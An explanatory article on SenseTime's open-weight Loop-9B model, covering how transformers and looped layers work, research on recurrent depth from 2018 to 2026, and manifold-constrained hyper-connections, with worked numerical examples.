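# SenseNova Loop-9B, SenseTime's open-weight model that runs its middle layers twice

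## How the layers of a language model work, and what it means to run them twice

SenseNova Loop-9B is a language model that the Chinese company SenseTime released on 17 November 2026. It has about nine billion parameters (the numbers set during training), accepts text and images, and produces text. It stores 32 layers but runs the middle ones twice, so each forward pass does 56 layers' worth of computation, as TechNode reported in *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026).

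SenseTime was founded in Hong Kong in 2014 and grew through facial and image recognition before turning to generative AI, according to Digital Today's *sensetime wages all out push with low cost ai strategy*. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist, which restricts what American suppliers may send it and gives it a reason to care about Chinese chips. In December 2021 the U.S. Department of the Treasury barred Americans from trading its securities because, according to *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, a SenseTime subsidiary had developed facial recognition that can identify ethnic Uyghurs. SenseTime denies the allegations. Generative AI brought in 79.9% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. In April SenseTime released SenseNova U1, which both interprets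 and generates images. In July it released SenseNova-Vision, a single system that TechNode reported handles tasks from text recognition to 3D reconstruction. In August it released U1.5 Lite, an eight-billion-parameter model that TechNode said can generate and edit images in 4K.

All of these have open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, a survey of new architectures, values such releases because outsiders can check a company's claims and people can keep private data on their own hardware. The Preview of Loop-9B, an early version from the start of November, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence on SenseNova's page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some open weights have tighter limits on use, and SenseNova-Vision's are for non-commercial purposes only, according to LibreYOLO's *SenseNovaVision7b*.

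### One token's way through the stack

Loop-9B is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The example in this section follows "equals", the last token of the input "13 times 7 equals".

The model first looks the token up in an embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. According to SenseTime's release text, *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版* (2026), Loop-9B's vocabulary has 248,320 entries and each list has 4,096 numbers, so the table contains about a billion parameters. The token's list is its hidden state, which at this point represents the word "equals" and contains nothing about 13 or 7.

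The hidden state then goes through the stack of layers, each of which consists of attention followed by a feed-forward network. Attention is the only place where one token's hidden state can take in information from other tokens. The layer multiplies every hidden state by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each of them a shorter list of numbers. It compares the query *q* of "equals" with the key *k* of every token so far, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values *v*:

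output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of a key. If the keys of "13" and "7" match the query well, their values dominate the average, and information about both numbers arrives at "equals".

The feed-forward network works on each token separately. In Loop-9B, it expands the token's 4,096 numbers to 12,288, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 4,096. These networks usually contain most of a transformer's parameters.

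Neither step replaces the hidden state. Each computes a change and adds it on:

h ← h + attention(h)
h ← h + feed-forward(h)

(Real models also rescale the numbers before each step.) This running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it, an early layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

After the last layer, the output head turns the final hidden state into a score for each entry in the vocabulary. If training has gone well, "91" scores high, or "9" if the vocabulary splits numbers into digits. One forward pass runs from the embedding table through the output head and produces one token. The program adds that token to the text and starts the next forward pass.

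The attention described above is called full attention. It takes more computation as the text grows, since the ten-thousandth token must be compared with ten thousand keys. To avoid recomputing those keys and their values for every new token, the program stores them in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token, at every layer that uses full attention, and for a long document it can take up more memory than the model's weights.

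Linear attention takes less compute than full attention because it keeps only a summary of fixed size. In the simplest version, the summary is a table of numbers, *S*. The model adds the product of each new token's value and key to the table (S ← S + vkᵀ), and reads the table by multiplying it by a query (Sq). Memory and work per token therefore stay constant however long the text gets. Recall is less exact, because a table of fixed size cannot hold a hundred thousand tokens separately and their contents get mixed together. Loop-9B uses three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer.

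### Storage, computation and depth

A parameter count such as "9B" invites confusion, because it is easy to take one number for three quantities that need not move together.

Storage is the number of parameters the model keeps, which determines how much memory the weights need. Engineers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, so nine billion of them take about 18 gigabytes. Quantization uses fewer bits per parameter, but rounding the numbers loses some accuracy. At exactly 4 bits each, the same weights would take 4.5 gigabytes. SenseTime's official 4-bit version takes about 4.9 because quantized files also hold scaling factors and often keep some parts at higher precision.

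Computation per token is the amount of arithmetic in one forward pass. It governs electricity and, in part, speed.

Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. In the earlier example, a person might work out 13 × 7 as 10 × 7 plus 3 × 7. The computation is three operations, but the depth is two, because two people could do the multiplications at the same time. More people wouldn't reduce the depth of this method any further, since the addition has to wait for both products. A given transformer may not multiply this way, but each of its layers needs the output of the layer below, so its depth is roughly the number of layers that run in sequence.

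In an ordinary transformer, adding a layer raises all three quantities. Other designs change them separately. A mixture-of-experts model stores many alternative feed-forward networks but sends each token through only a few, so it stores more parameters than it uses. One version of SenseNova U1 is a mixture-of-experts model, and the "A3B" in its name means, by convention, that about three billion parameters are active for each token. A looped transformer runs some of its layers repeatedly with the same weights, so it uses more parameters than it stores, counting each repeat. Researchers also call this design recurrent depth. The coding model in *LoopCoder* is labeled 40B-A80B, which by the same convention means 40 billion parameters stored and 80 billion used.

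For example, a toy model might have four layers, A, B, C and D, with 100 million parameters each, ignoring the embedding table. Normally a token goes through A, B, C, D. If the middle two layers run twice, the order becomes A, B, C, B, C, D. B and C are the loop block, and one run through them is a pass. A forward pass, by contrast, is all six steps. The file on disk still holds the same 400 million parameters, but each token now gets six layers' worth of computation, and each step has to wait for the previous one to finish.

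| Toy model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token, repeats included | Depth in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, each run once | 400 million | 400 million | 4 |
| Four layers, middle two run twice | 400 million | 600 million | 6 |
| Six layers, each run once | 600 million | 600 million | 6 |
| Four wider layers of 150 million | 600 million | 600 million | 4 |
| Four mixture-of-experts layers | 1,600 million | 400 million | 4 |

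SenseTime says Loop-9B has about 14.6 billion effective parameters, counting each layer's parameters once for every time the layer runs. This figure corresponds to the middle column of numbers in the table. The model stores only about nine billion parameters. The 5.6 billion difference comes from counting the 24 layers of the loop block a second time, at about 230 million parameters per layer.

Running the same layer again can be useful because its input has changed. The layer is a fixed function, but on the second pass B receives a hidden state to which C has already added something. Many ordinary mathematical methods also improve a result by reapplying the same rule. For example, one can find the square root of 2 by starting with a guess *x* and repeatedly replacing it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. A guess of 1 becomes 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, which is right to four decimals.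 Training has to find weights for B and C that are useful on both passes, which is harder than finding weights that are useful on one.

That demand also limits what looping can do. An ordinary six-layer model could copy the looped toy's weights in the order A, B, C, B, C, D and compute exactly the same thing. Its six layers can also all differ, so it can do things the looped model cannot. The looped model can therefore represent no more than an ordinary model of the same width and depth, though it might still learn better from limited data, as constrained models sometimes do. Its advantage is that it needs a third less memory for its weights.

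If the looped toy model beats the plain four-layer version, the reason may be the loop itself or just the extra 50% of computation per token. A compute-matched comparison, which gives both models the same amount of computation, can distinguish the two explanations. One could compare the looped model with the six-layer model, or train the four-layer model for longer until both have used the same total computation.

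The memory saving does not automatically extend to the KV cache, because the second pass produces new hidden states and, from them, new keys and values. Unless the designers find a way to share these between passes, a looped toy model with full attention in every layer fills its cache as fast as a six-layer model would.

### Two ways to spend more computation on a question

A plain transformer runs the same number of layers for every token, whether the next word is obvious or the answer to a hard problem. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than those layers can perform, one forward pass will not solve it.

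One remedy is to have the model write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in text that comes before the answer, such as "10 times 7 is 70, 3 times 7 is 21, together 91." Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so the four-layer toy can do up to 400 layer runs in sequence over a chain of 100 tokens. SenseTime trained its April 2025 model, SenseNova V6, with long chains of thought, according to China Daily's *SenseTime unveils large model SenseNova V6* (2025).

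When a model reasons by writing text, only the token it chooses goes back to the bottom of the stack. Loop-9B has a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, so each token carries at most about 18 bits. The hidden state that produced the token has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at the usual 16-bit precision. The model can also use the KV cache when it processes later tokens, but each layer's keys and values are computed from the hidden states that entered that layer, so results from the top of the stack can reach the bottom only as written text. A long chain of reasoning also takes time and fills the cache.

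The other remedy is to do more computation on each token before producing any output, and looping is one way to do that. The hidden state goes from one pass to the next at full width, without the model choosing a word in between, and the text gets no longer. But a model with a fixed number of passes does the extra computation on every token, even commas, and two passes add far less depth than writing a few hundred tokens does.

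A model can both run its layers twice and write out its reasoning. In the sample code in *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版*, the model writes out its reasoning in a thinking mode, which is on by default and which the user can switch off. The loop block runs twice whether or not thinking mode is on.

Some researchers regard the extra passes as a form of reasoning, which they call latent reasoning, as in the title of *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025). Such reasoning would take place in hidden states, each made up of 4,096 unlabeled numbers, so people couldn't read it as they can a chain of thought. This raises a concern about the monitorability of looped models, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning.

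## Looped models from 2018 to mid-2026

A looped version of the transformer appeared in 2018, a year after the original. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) replaced the stack of different layers with one set of weights that runs repeatedly. They wanted to fix the ordinary transformer's failure at simple tasks such as copying a string longer than any in its training data. Older recurrent networks, which apply the same rule at every step, handle such tasks easily. The Universal Transformer adds a signal for the step number to each hidden state so that the shared weights can behave differently on each pass.

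The Universal Transformer can also stop early. After each step, it computes a halting probability for every token. Once a token's probabilities add up to nearly one, its hidden state stays fixed while the model keeps updating the other tokens, up to a maximum number of steps.

On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories, an ordinary transformer trained on all the tasks together got 22.1% of answers wrong and failed 12 tasks. The looped model with halting got 0.29% wrong and failed none. It averaged 2.3 steps per token when the answer depended on one sentence, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. On LAMBADA, where predicting a missing word requires the wider passage, a looped model with a fixed six steps predicted the word correctly 17% of the time, and the ordinary transformer never did. Looping also improved translation, though halting made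 it slightly worse.

Later researchers mostly dropped the halting, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026). *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) gives one reason. It tested whether a Universal Transformer could tell if two points in a network were connected, and the learned number of steps barely grew on harder cases. At eight or more links, the model did no better than chance. Interest in sharing weights also faded as language models grew, because looped models were worse at predicting text than ordinary ones of the same depth.

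### What extra depth can compute

Theory gave researchers one reason to return to looping. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied problems that need many consecutive steps, such as deciding whether a route exists between two towns on a map. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the route problem for maps of every size. They proved that a looped transformer can, provided its number of passes grows with the logarithm of the number of towns.

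The proof works by doubling. After *p* passes the model holds a table *R*ₚ, in which *R*ₚ(*i*, *j*) is true if one can get from town *i* to town *j* in at most 2ᵖ steps. The next pass looks for a halfway point:

Rₚ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some town k, Rₚ(i, k) and Rₚ(k, j) are both true

Since the rule never changes, the same two layers can apply it on every pass. Ten passes cover 1,000 towns and eleven cover 2,000. Extra width is a poor substitute because it would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. A chain of thought would also need more than a logarithmic number of steps.

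The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never produce them. The construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens as scratch space for *n* towns, or about two million for 128 towns. However, Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers to track a series of shuffles of five objects, and depth mattered there too. Doubling the length of the series required about five more layers. With depth fixed at six layers, doubling the width let the model track only about seven more shuffles.

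Loop-9B always makes two passes through its middle layers, so it runs 56 layers in sequence instead of 32. This should allow longer chains of steps, but their length is still limited.

### Half the layers, run twice

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues at Google Research (2025) tested whether depth helps less when the extra layers have no weights of their own. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, they compared *k* layers run *L* times with *k* × *L* different layers, which take the same computation. On some artificial tasks, the two performed almost equally well. A single layer run 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with 100% for 12 different layers. A single layer run once never got the sum right.

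They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens, using a 24-layer model with a billion parameters as the baseline. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Perplexity | Recall of facts | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
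| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, middle four run four times | 7.81 | 11.0 | 28.3 | 56.5 |

Running 12 layers twice closed only about a third of the gap to the 24-layer model in both perplexity and recall. But the looped model beat the 24-layer one at maths and at simple reasoning, such as tracing chains of assignments (*a* = 1, *b* = *a*). Looping only the middle layers, as Loop-9B does, improved prediction and recall but eliminated the lead in maths. The argument for this layout is that the first and last layers are specialised for converting tokens into the model's internal representation and back.

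Saunshi and colleagues also trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that made its successive blocks of four layers resemble one another. Its perplexity was 7.38, slightly better than the baseline's, and it scored 36.4 on maths word problems, much better than the baseline. Some of the benefit of looping may therefore come from pushing layers to do similar work. A developer can do that without looping, but this does not save any memory.

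### Many passes: Huginn and Ouro

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) took looping much further in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers: two at the start, four in the loop block and two at the end. They drew the number of passes at random during training, with a mean of 32, so that users could choose the number when running the model. At 32 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Every pass also receives the output of the first two layers, which keeps the computation tied to the input.

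Two training runs failed before one worked. In the first, the hidden states of all tokens became nearly identical. In the second, the loop block learned to ignore its previous output, so 32 passes predicted text no better than one. Changing the normalization (the rescaling of numbers inside each layer) and lowering the learning rate solved the problem.

After training on 800 billion tokens, Huginn solved 34.8% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, when it made 32 passes, and none when it made one. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that makes only a single pass. After 180 billion tokens, that version solved 1.8% and Huginn solved 9.0%. The comparison favours Huginn, which ran 132 layers per token on average, while the single-pass version ran eight. Training Huginn took almost as much computation per token as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. OLMo-2, an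 ordinary seven-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text, solved 62%.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that the delay and the KV cache both normally grow with the number of passes, which can rule out devices with little memory.

Ouro, which Zhu and colleagues built at ByteDance and several universities, makes fewer passes and was trained on far more text. It runs its whole stack four times and comes in two sizes, 1.4 billion parameters with 24 layers and 2.6 billion with 48. The developers began with eight passes but cut them to four when training became unstable. After training on 7.7 trillion tokens, the smaller model scored 82.4 on the maths test MATH500, against 59.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has no loop. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.4 to Qwen's 73.2. The two models were trained on different data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the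 loop. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters also take more computation per token than one pass through four billion.

Tests of the same model with different numbers of passes are more informative. On MMLU, the smaller Ouro scored 41.2 with one pass, 60.4 with two, 66.7 with three and 67.5 with four, then slipped to 64.5 with eight. The fall was steeper on long problems. The reasoning version of the larger model scored 70.3 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with three passes and 39.0 with eight. Adding passes to a finished model is thus no reliable way to improve it. (SenseTime later tried one to four passes on Loop-9B.)

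Zhu and colleagues also used small models to find out what looping improves. When they trained models to memorize invented biographies, looped and ordinary ones both stored about two bits per parameter, so looping did not help them store more facts. It did help with nested arithmetic, where the model had to give the answer without writing any steps. On the hardest version, a model with three layers run four times got 92.2% right, while one with 12 different layers got 34.8%. But six layers run twice got only 35.1%, so two passes gave almost none of the advantage that four did.

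Ouro revived the learned stopping of 2018, using a gate that estimates after each pass whether another is worthwhile. At an average of 2.5 passes, the model still scored about 66% on MMLU. But the gate caused trouble in reinforcement learning, because fast text-generation software is built for every token to take the same path through the model. Keeping only the last pass's keys and values during text generation was simpler and worked better. It shrank the cache to a quarter of its size and hardly changed the GSM8K score.

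### The objection: equal compute

Most studies of looping compare models with the same number of stored parameters rather than the same compute, as *SMELT* (2026) points out. When compute is matched, looped models trained from scratch have tended to predict text less well than unlooped ones.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the difference with 116 training runs. All the models in the main comparison ran 20 layers per token. Some had 20 different layers, while others looped a middle block two, four or eight times. The researchers then estimated how many parameters an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well after the same amount of training text:

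N_effective = N_once + r^φ × N_loop

*N*_once is the number of parameters that run once, *N*_loop is the number in the loop block, and *r* is the number of passes. A φ of 1 would mean that repeating a layer is as good as adding a new one, and a φ of 0 would mean that repeating it achieves nothing. They found a φ of 0.46, so running a block twice is worth about as much as having 1.38 blocks (2^0.46). With four passes, a model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary model with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

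SenseTime's figure of 14.6 billion effective parameters for Loop-9B amounts to setting φ to 1. At φ = 0.46, the second pass through the 5.6-billion-parameter loop block would add the equivalent of about 2.1 billion parameters. This estimate is rough because the measured models were much smaller and φ varies with the design. φ fell to 0.38 when the researchers trained on only the last few passes, a shortcut also used for Huginn. Adding parallel residual streams, which Loop-9B has in another form, raised it to 0.65.

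Other laboratories found penalties of a similar size. Schwethelm and colleagues found that perplexity was 3 to 6% higher with two passes than with separate layers, and Saunshi and colleagues found that it was about 7% higher. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), from the Korean university KAIST, the Montreal institute Mila and Google, reported an increase of about 3%.

Bae and colleagues avoided the penalty by giving different tokens different numbers of passes. A small router scores every token before each pass, and only the highest-scoring share continues. Their two-pass model had 167 million parameters, against 315 million for the ordinary one. With equal training compute, it predicted text better and averaged 43.1% on six benchmarks, against 42.3%. Because many tokens skipped later passes, it could train on 27 billion tokens with the compute otherwise needed for 20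 billion. However, ranking the tokens of a text against one another uses information about later tokens, which the model doesn't have when it is writing. The researchers added a training objective to work around this. In tests with up to three passes, on designs based on models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the method did worse than ordinary models at the smallest size and roughly matched or beat them at larger sizes.

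Two more scaling studies suggest that plain looping has limits. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) fitted a formula in which separate layers give a better model than repeated ones at the same compute. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses a formula in which each extra pass adds less than the one before, and the model's effective size approaches a ceiling.

The answer changes when memory is the constraint. *Parcae* (2026) fixed the number of parameters, at 140 million and 370 million, and found that the best use of a growing compute budget was to increase the passes and the training text together. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that looped models outperform ordinary ones at equal compute. Its two-pass models, trained on 80 tokens per parameter, needed less computation to reach a given prediction accuracy than ordinary models trained on 160.

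These findings are compatible because the ordinary models' compute was used differently. Schwethelm and colleagues used it for extra parameters, while *How to Loop Your Transformer* used it to train on ever more text, which brings diminishing returns. A company that wants a small model and can train it for a long time is closer to the second case, so looping may suit it even if a larger ordinary model would be better.

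### Converting a trained model

Another reply to the objection is to avoid most of the looped training. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025), McLeish, Li and colleagues converted trained ordinary models into looped ones. They divided the layers into an opening part, a loop block and a closing part, then trained further while gradually raising the number of passes, so the early steps took less compute. On mathematics, the converted models did better than the originals did when trained further with the same amount of compute. Matching the compute makes this a fairer test than Huginn's.

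*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) released looped models converted from OLMo-2 and Llama 3.2, each with about a billion parameters. A penalty during conversion kept each model's predictions close to the original's so that it didn't lose existing abilities.

*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) treats that loss as one of two central problems. The other is a mismatch in the input to the loop block's first layer. That layer learned to process the output of the layer below it, but when the converted model repeats the block, the layer instead receives the output of the block's last layer, which may be quite different.

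*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), which describes a looped model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, reports that training from scratch worked significantly better than conversion, but gives no scores for the comparison. Boss Zhipin had 28 trillion tokens to train on. A laboratory with those resources may reasonably choose differently from one with a few GPUs and a good model to start from.

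### The nearest forerunners of Loop-9B

In September 2026, rumours linked recurrent depth to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Raschka (2026) discussed the subject in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. A month later, *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) described how to prune a trained vision-language model and loop part of what remains. Like Loop-9B, the resulting model handles images as well as text. A small adapter combines the output of each pass with the output of the opening layers, much as Huginn does. The new model's KV cache also grows with the number of passes.

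Nanbeige4.2-3B, from July 2026, reads only text but is closer to Loop-9B as a product. It has open weights and three billion parameters outside the embedding table, and it runs its whole stack of layers twice. In its developers' tests, more than two passes added little, slowed training and made it less stable. Its base version scored 92.7 on GSM8K, against 85.9 for an earlier Nanbeige model of the same size. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the score rose from 47.6 to 63.8. The developers also enlarged and improved the training data, which probably explains much of the MMLU-Pro gain, since looping doesn't increase the number of facts a model can store.

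Sharing keys and values between Nanbeige4.2-3B's two passes would have halved the cache, but it reduced the gains from looping, so the developers kept them separate. When a user asked on Hugging Face why the model was slower and used more memory than the slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B, the developers replied in the thread *Why is it much slower and much more memory hungry* that looping and separate caches do slow it down. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) found that on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, the doubled attention memory ruled out the long chains of thought that the model needs for multi-step tasks.

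Another user listed its code's settings in a post titled *Undocumented config params + two questions on loop depth and length-control RL*. They include a switch for splitting the loop, so that only some of the layers repeat, and one for manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which carry several residual streams side by side. SenseTime used both ideas in Loop-9B four months later.

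## Carrying two streams between layers, from the research of 2024 and 2025 to Loop-9B

The second unusual part of Loop-9B is its residual stream, the running sum that carries the hidden state *x* from layer to layer. The ordinary update is

x ← x + F(x)

where F is one step of a layer, either attention or the feed-forward network. Every output enters the sum with a weight of exactly one, and the starting value passes through unchanged, a property that researchers call identity mapping. It helps training, because the correction signals that travel backwards through the layers have an equally clear path.

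The fixed weight has a drawback. In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that neighbouring layers in a one-billion-parameter model of the usual design received very similar inputs, which suggests that each layer was changing little. (The work comes from ByteDance, and its first author, Defa Zhu, is not the Zhu of Ouro.) Rescaling the numbers after each addition, instead of before each step, reduces the similarity but makes the training signal fade on its way back to the early layers. The researchers therefore let the network learn the weights.

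### Several streams instead of one

Hyper-connections replace the single hidden state with several parallel ones, or streams. With two streams, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each step works like this:

u = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂
x₁ ← m₁₁x₁ + m₁₂x₂ + w₁F(u)
x₂ ← m₂₁x₁ + m₂₂x₂ + w₂F(u)

The read weights *r* blend the streams into one input of normal width, so attention and the feed-forward network do no more work than before. The write weights *w* set how much of the output goes to each stream, and the mixing weights *m* set how much of each old stream goes into each new one. For any number of streams, stacked as the rows of a table *X*, the update is

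X ← MX + wF(rX)

At the start of training, all the streams are identical, *M* leaves each one unchanged, and every write weight is one. The network therefore starts out behaving exactly like an ordinary transformer, and training can move it away from that behavior. After the last layer, the model adds the streams together.

The learned weights can change how the layers are arranged. Two consecutive steps run in sequence if the second reads from the stream the first has just changed, and effectively in parallel if it reads from a stream the first has not written to. The weights can also produce any arrangement between these two. In the dynamic version, the model computes the weights for each token from the contents of its streams.

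Defa Zhu and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens with different numbers of streams. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 18.02. Learned weights on a single stream made it slightly worse, at 18.13. Two streams lowered it to 17.95, four to 17.51 and eight to 17.45, so four streams gave most of the gain. Without one squashing function in the calculation of the weights, two streams reached 17.66. A mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters benefited more, and with four streams it converged 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary version.

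### How free mixing goes wrong

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, tried hyper-connections in a larger model. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) first tested which of the learned weights matter. Learned mixing alone lowered the training loss by 0.022, and adding learned reading and writing brought the total reduction to only 0.027. Mixing is therefore the most valuable part of the design, but it also causes the problems.

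The trouble comes from repeated mixing. Each step adds its output to the streams once, but its mixing matrix acts on everything already in them, and the next step's matrix acts on the result. After *L* steps, the model has multiplied the starting streams by the product M_L ⋯ M₂M₁. Suppose that every matrix has the rows [0.7, 0.4] and [0.4, 0.7]. Each row sums to 1.1, so two identical streams grow by 10% per step. After 48 steps they are 97 times as large, and after 96 steps more than 9,000 times. If the rows summed to 0.9 instead, 96 steps would shrink the streams to about 0.00004 of their original size.

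Similarly, the training loss of DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter, four-stream model jumped unexpectedly at around step 12,000. To see why, Xie and colleagues multiplied successive mixing matrices together and took the largest row sum of the product, ignoring minus signs. This is the most that mixing could amplify a signal going forward through the model, and the largest column sum is the equivalent for the training signal going back. Both should stay near 1, but the measured peaks reached about 3,000.

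Defa Zhu and colleagues had seen no jumps in their one-billion-parameter runs, so the jumps probably depend on model size. The unstable model still finished training and beat the ordinary version on all eight of DeepSeek's benchmarks. But few companies would risk a much larger training run on a design with such jumps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a later series of DeepSeek models, gives frequent numerical instability as the reason plain hyper-connections are hard to scale.

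### Rows and columns that sum to one

DeepSeek's remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to one. The "manifold" in the name is the set of all such matrices.

The row condition makes each new stream a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't produce a number larger than the largest it started with. The column condition means that each old stream is divided completely among the new ones, so the sum of the streams stays the same. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold however many times the streams are mixed. With a single stream, the only permitted matrix is the number 1, which gives the ordinary residual update.

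Ordinary training doesn't keep the learned matrices within these conditions, so in mHC the model computes unrestricted scores from the current streams and then converts them. It first replaces each score *s* with e^s, which is always positive. It then divides every column by its sum, then every row by its sum, and repeats both divisions. This procedure is called Sinkhorn normalization, and DeepSeek used 20 rounds of it. The read and write weights need only a simple function that keeps read weights between 0 and 1 and write weights between 0 and 2, so that contributions don't cancel each other out.

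With the constraint, the peak amplification in the 27-billion-parameter model fell from about 3,000 to 1.6. (It isn't exactly 1 because 20 rounds give only an approximate answer.) The loss no longer jumped and ended 0.021 below that of the ordinary model. The benchmark scores show how much the streams contributed and how much the constraint did:

| Benchmark | Ordinary | Hyper-connections | mHC |
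|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from having several streams. The constraint adds at most 2.3 points and lowers the MATH score by 0.4, so its main value is making large models train reliably. The lead over ordinary models shrank only slightly as DeepSeek scaled its models from 3 billion to 27 billion parameters, and the company has since used mHC in its V4 series.

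The extra streams add negligible arithmetic but substantial memory traffic. For a hidden state of *C* numbers, an ordinary update reads 2*C* numbers and writes *C*. By DeepSeek's count, a plain implementation of hyper-connections with four streams reads about 21*C* and writes 13*C*, roughly eleven times the ordinary traffic. With two streams, the same formula gives six times the ordinary traffic. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the traffic by merging several operations into one program on the chip. They also saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. With these changes, mHC with four streams added 6.7% to training time.

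Training slows more for developers without such software. Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026), in *Hyperloop Transformers*, used a straightforward implementation on a billion-parameter model, and training slowed from 367,000 tokens per second to 237,000.

### The two-stream case by hand

With two streams, as in Loop-9B, the constraint leaves only one free number. If the top left entry is *a*, the first row forces the top right to be 1 − a, the first column forces the bottom left to be 1 − a, and the last entry must then be *a* again:

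M = [a, 1 − a; 1 − a, a]

Mixing turns *x*₁ into ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ and *x*₂ into (1 − a)x₁ + ax₂. Adding and subtracting these shows what has happened:

new sum = x₁ + x₂
new difference = (2a − 1)(x₁ − x₂)

For example, if a = 2/3 and the streams hold 10 and 4 at some position, mixing changes them to 8 and 6. The sum is still 14, but the difference shrinks to a third, from 6 to 2. At a = 1 the streams don't mix, at a = 0 they swap places, and at a = 1/2 they become identical.

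The sum, or equally the average, behaves like the hidden state of an ordinary transformer. Mixing leaves it alone, and each step adds its output to it:

average ← average + ½(w₁ + w₂)F(u)

*The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves the general version, for any number of streams. Anything the second stream adds must therefore be in the difference between the streams, which can fade quickly. At *a* = 0.9, the difference drops to about a tenth in ten steps unless new outputs renew it. Even at *a* = 0.99, only 38% is left after the 48 steps of one pass through Loop-9B's loop block. The model can preserve information in the difference only if *a* stays very close to 1.

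*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) describes the learned mixing between streams as near-identity, meaning that each stream mostly stays as it is. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *DeepSeek mHC多流残差坍塌失效了？* (2026), reports the same for layers 22 to 42 of a four-stream model, and reports that reading and writing concentrate on about two of the streams. Disabling the weakest route for reading and writing lowered the average score on six tasks by at most 0.38 points. These results suggest that using two streams instead of four is reasonable, although a model trained with only two may use them differently.

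Other researchers want to stop the fading. *oHC* (2026) replaces the doubly stochastic matrices with four-dimensional rotations. A rotation preserves the streams' overall size, so nothing in them has to shrink, but unlike a doubly stochastic matrix, it doesn't guarantee that their sum stays the same.

Sinkhorn normalization is also easy to follow with two streams. Suppose that the exponentials of the scores are [4, 1; 1, 1]. The columns sum to 5 and 2, so dividing by these gives [0.8, 0.5; 0.2, 0.5]. Now the rows sum to 1.3 and 0.7, and dividing by those completes the first round. Two more rounds give the following:

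| Stage | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 1, after columns | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Round 1, after rows | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| Round 2, after columns | 0.683 | 0.350 | 0.317 | 0.650 |
| Round 2, after rows | 0.661 | 0.339 | 0.328 | 0.672 |
| Round 3, after columns | 0.668 | 0.335 | 0.332 | 0.665 |
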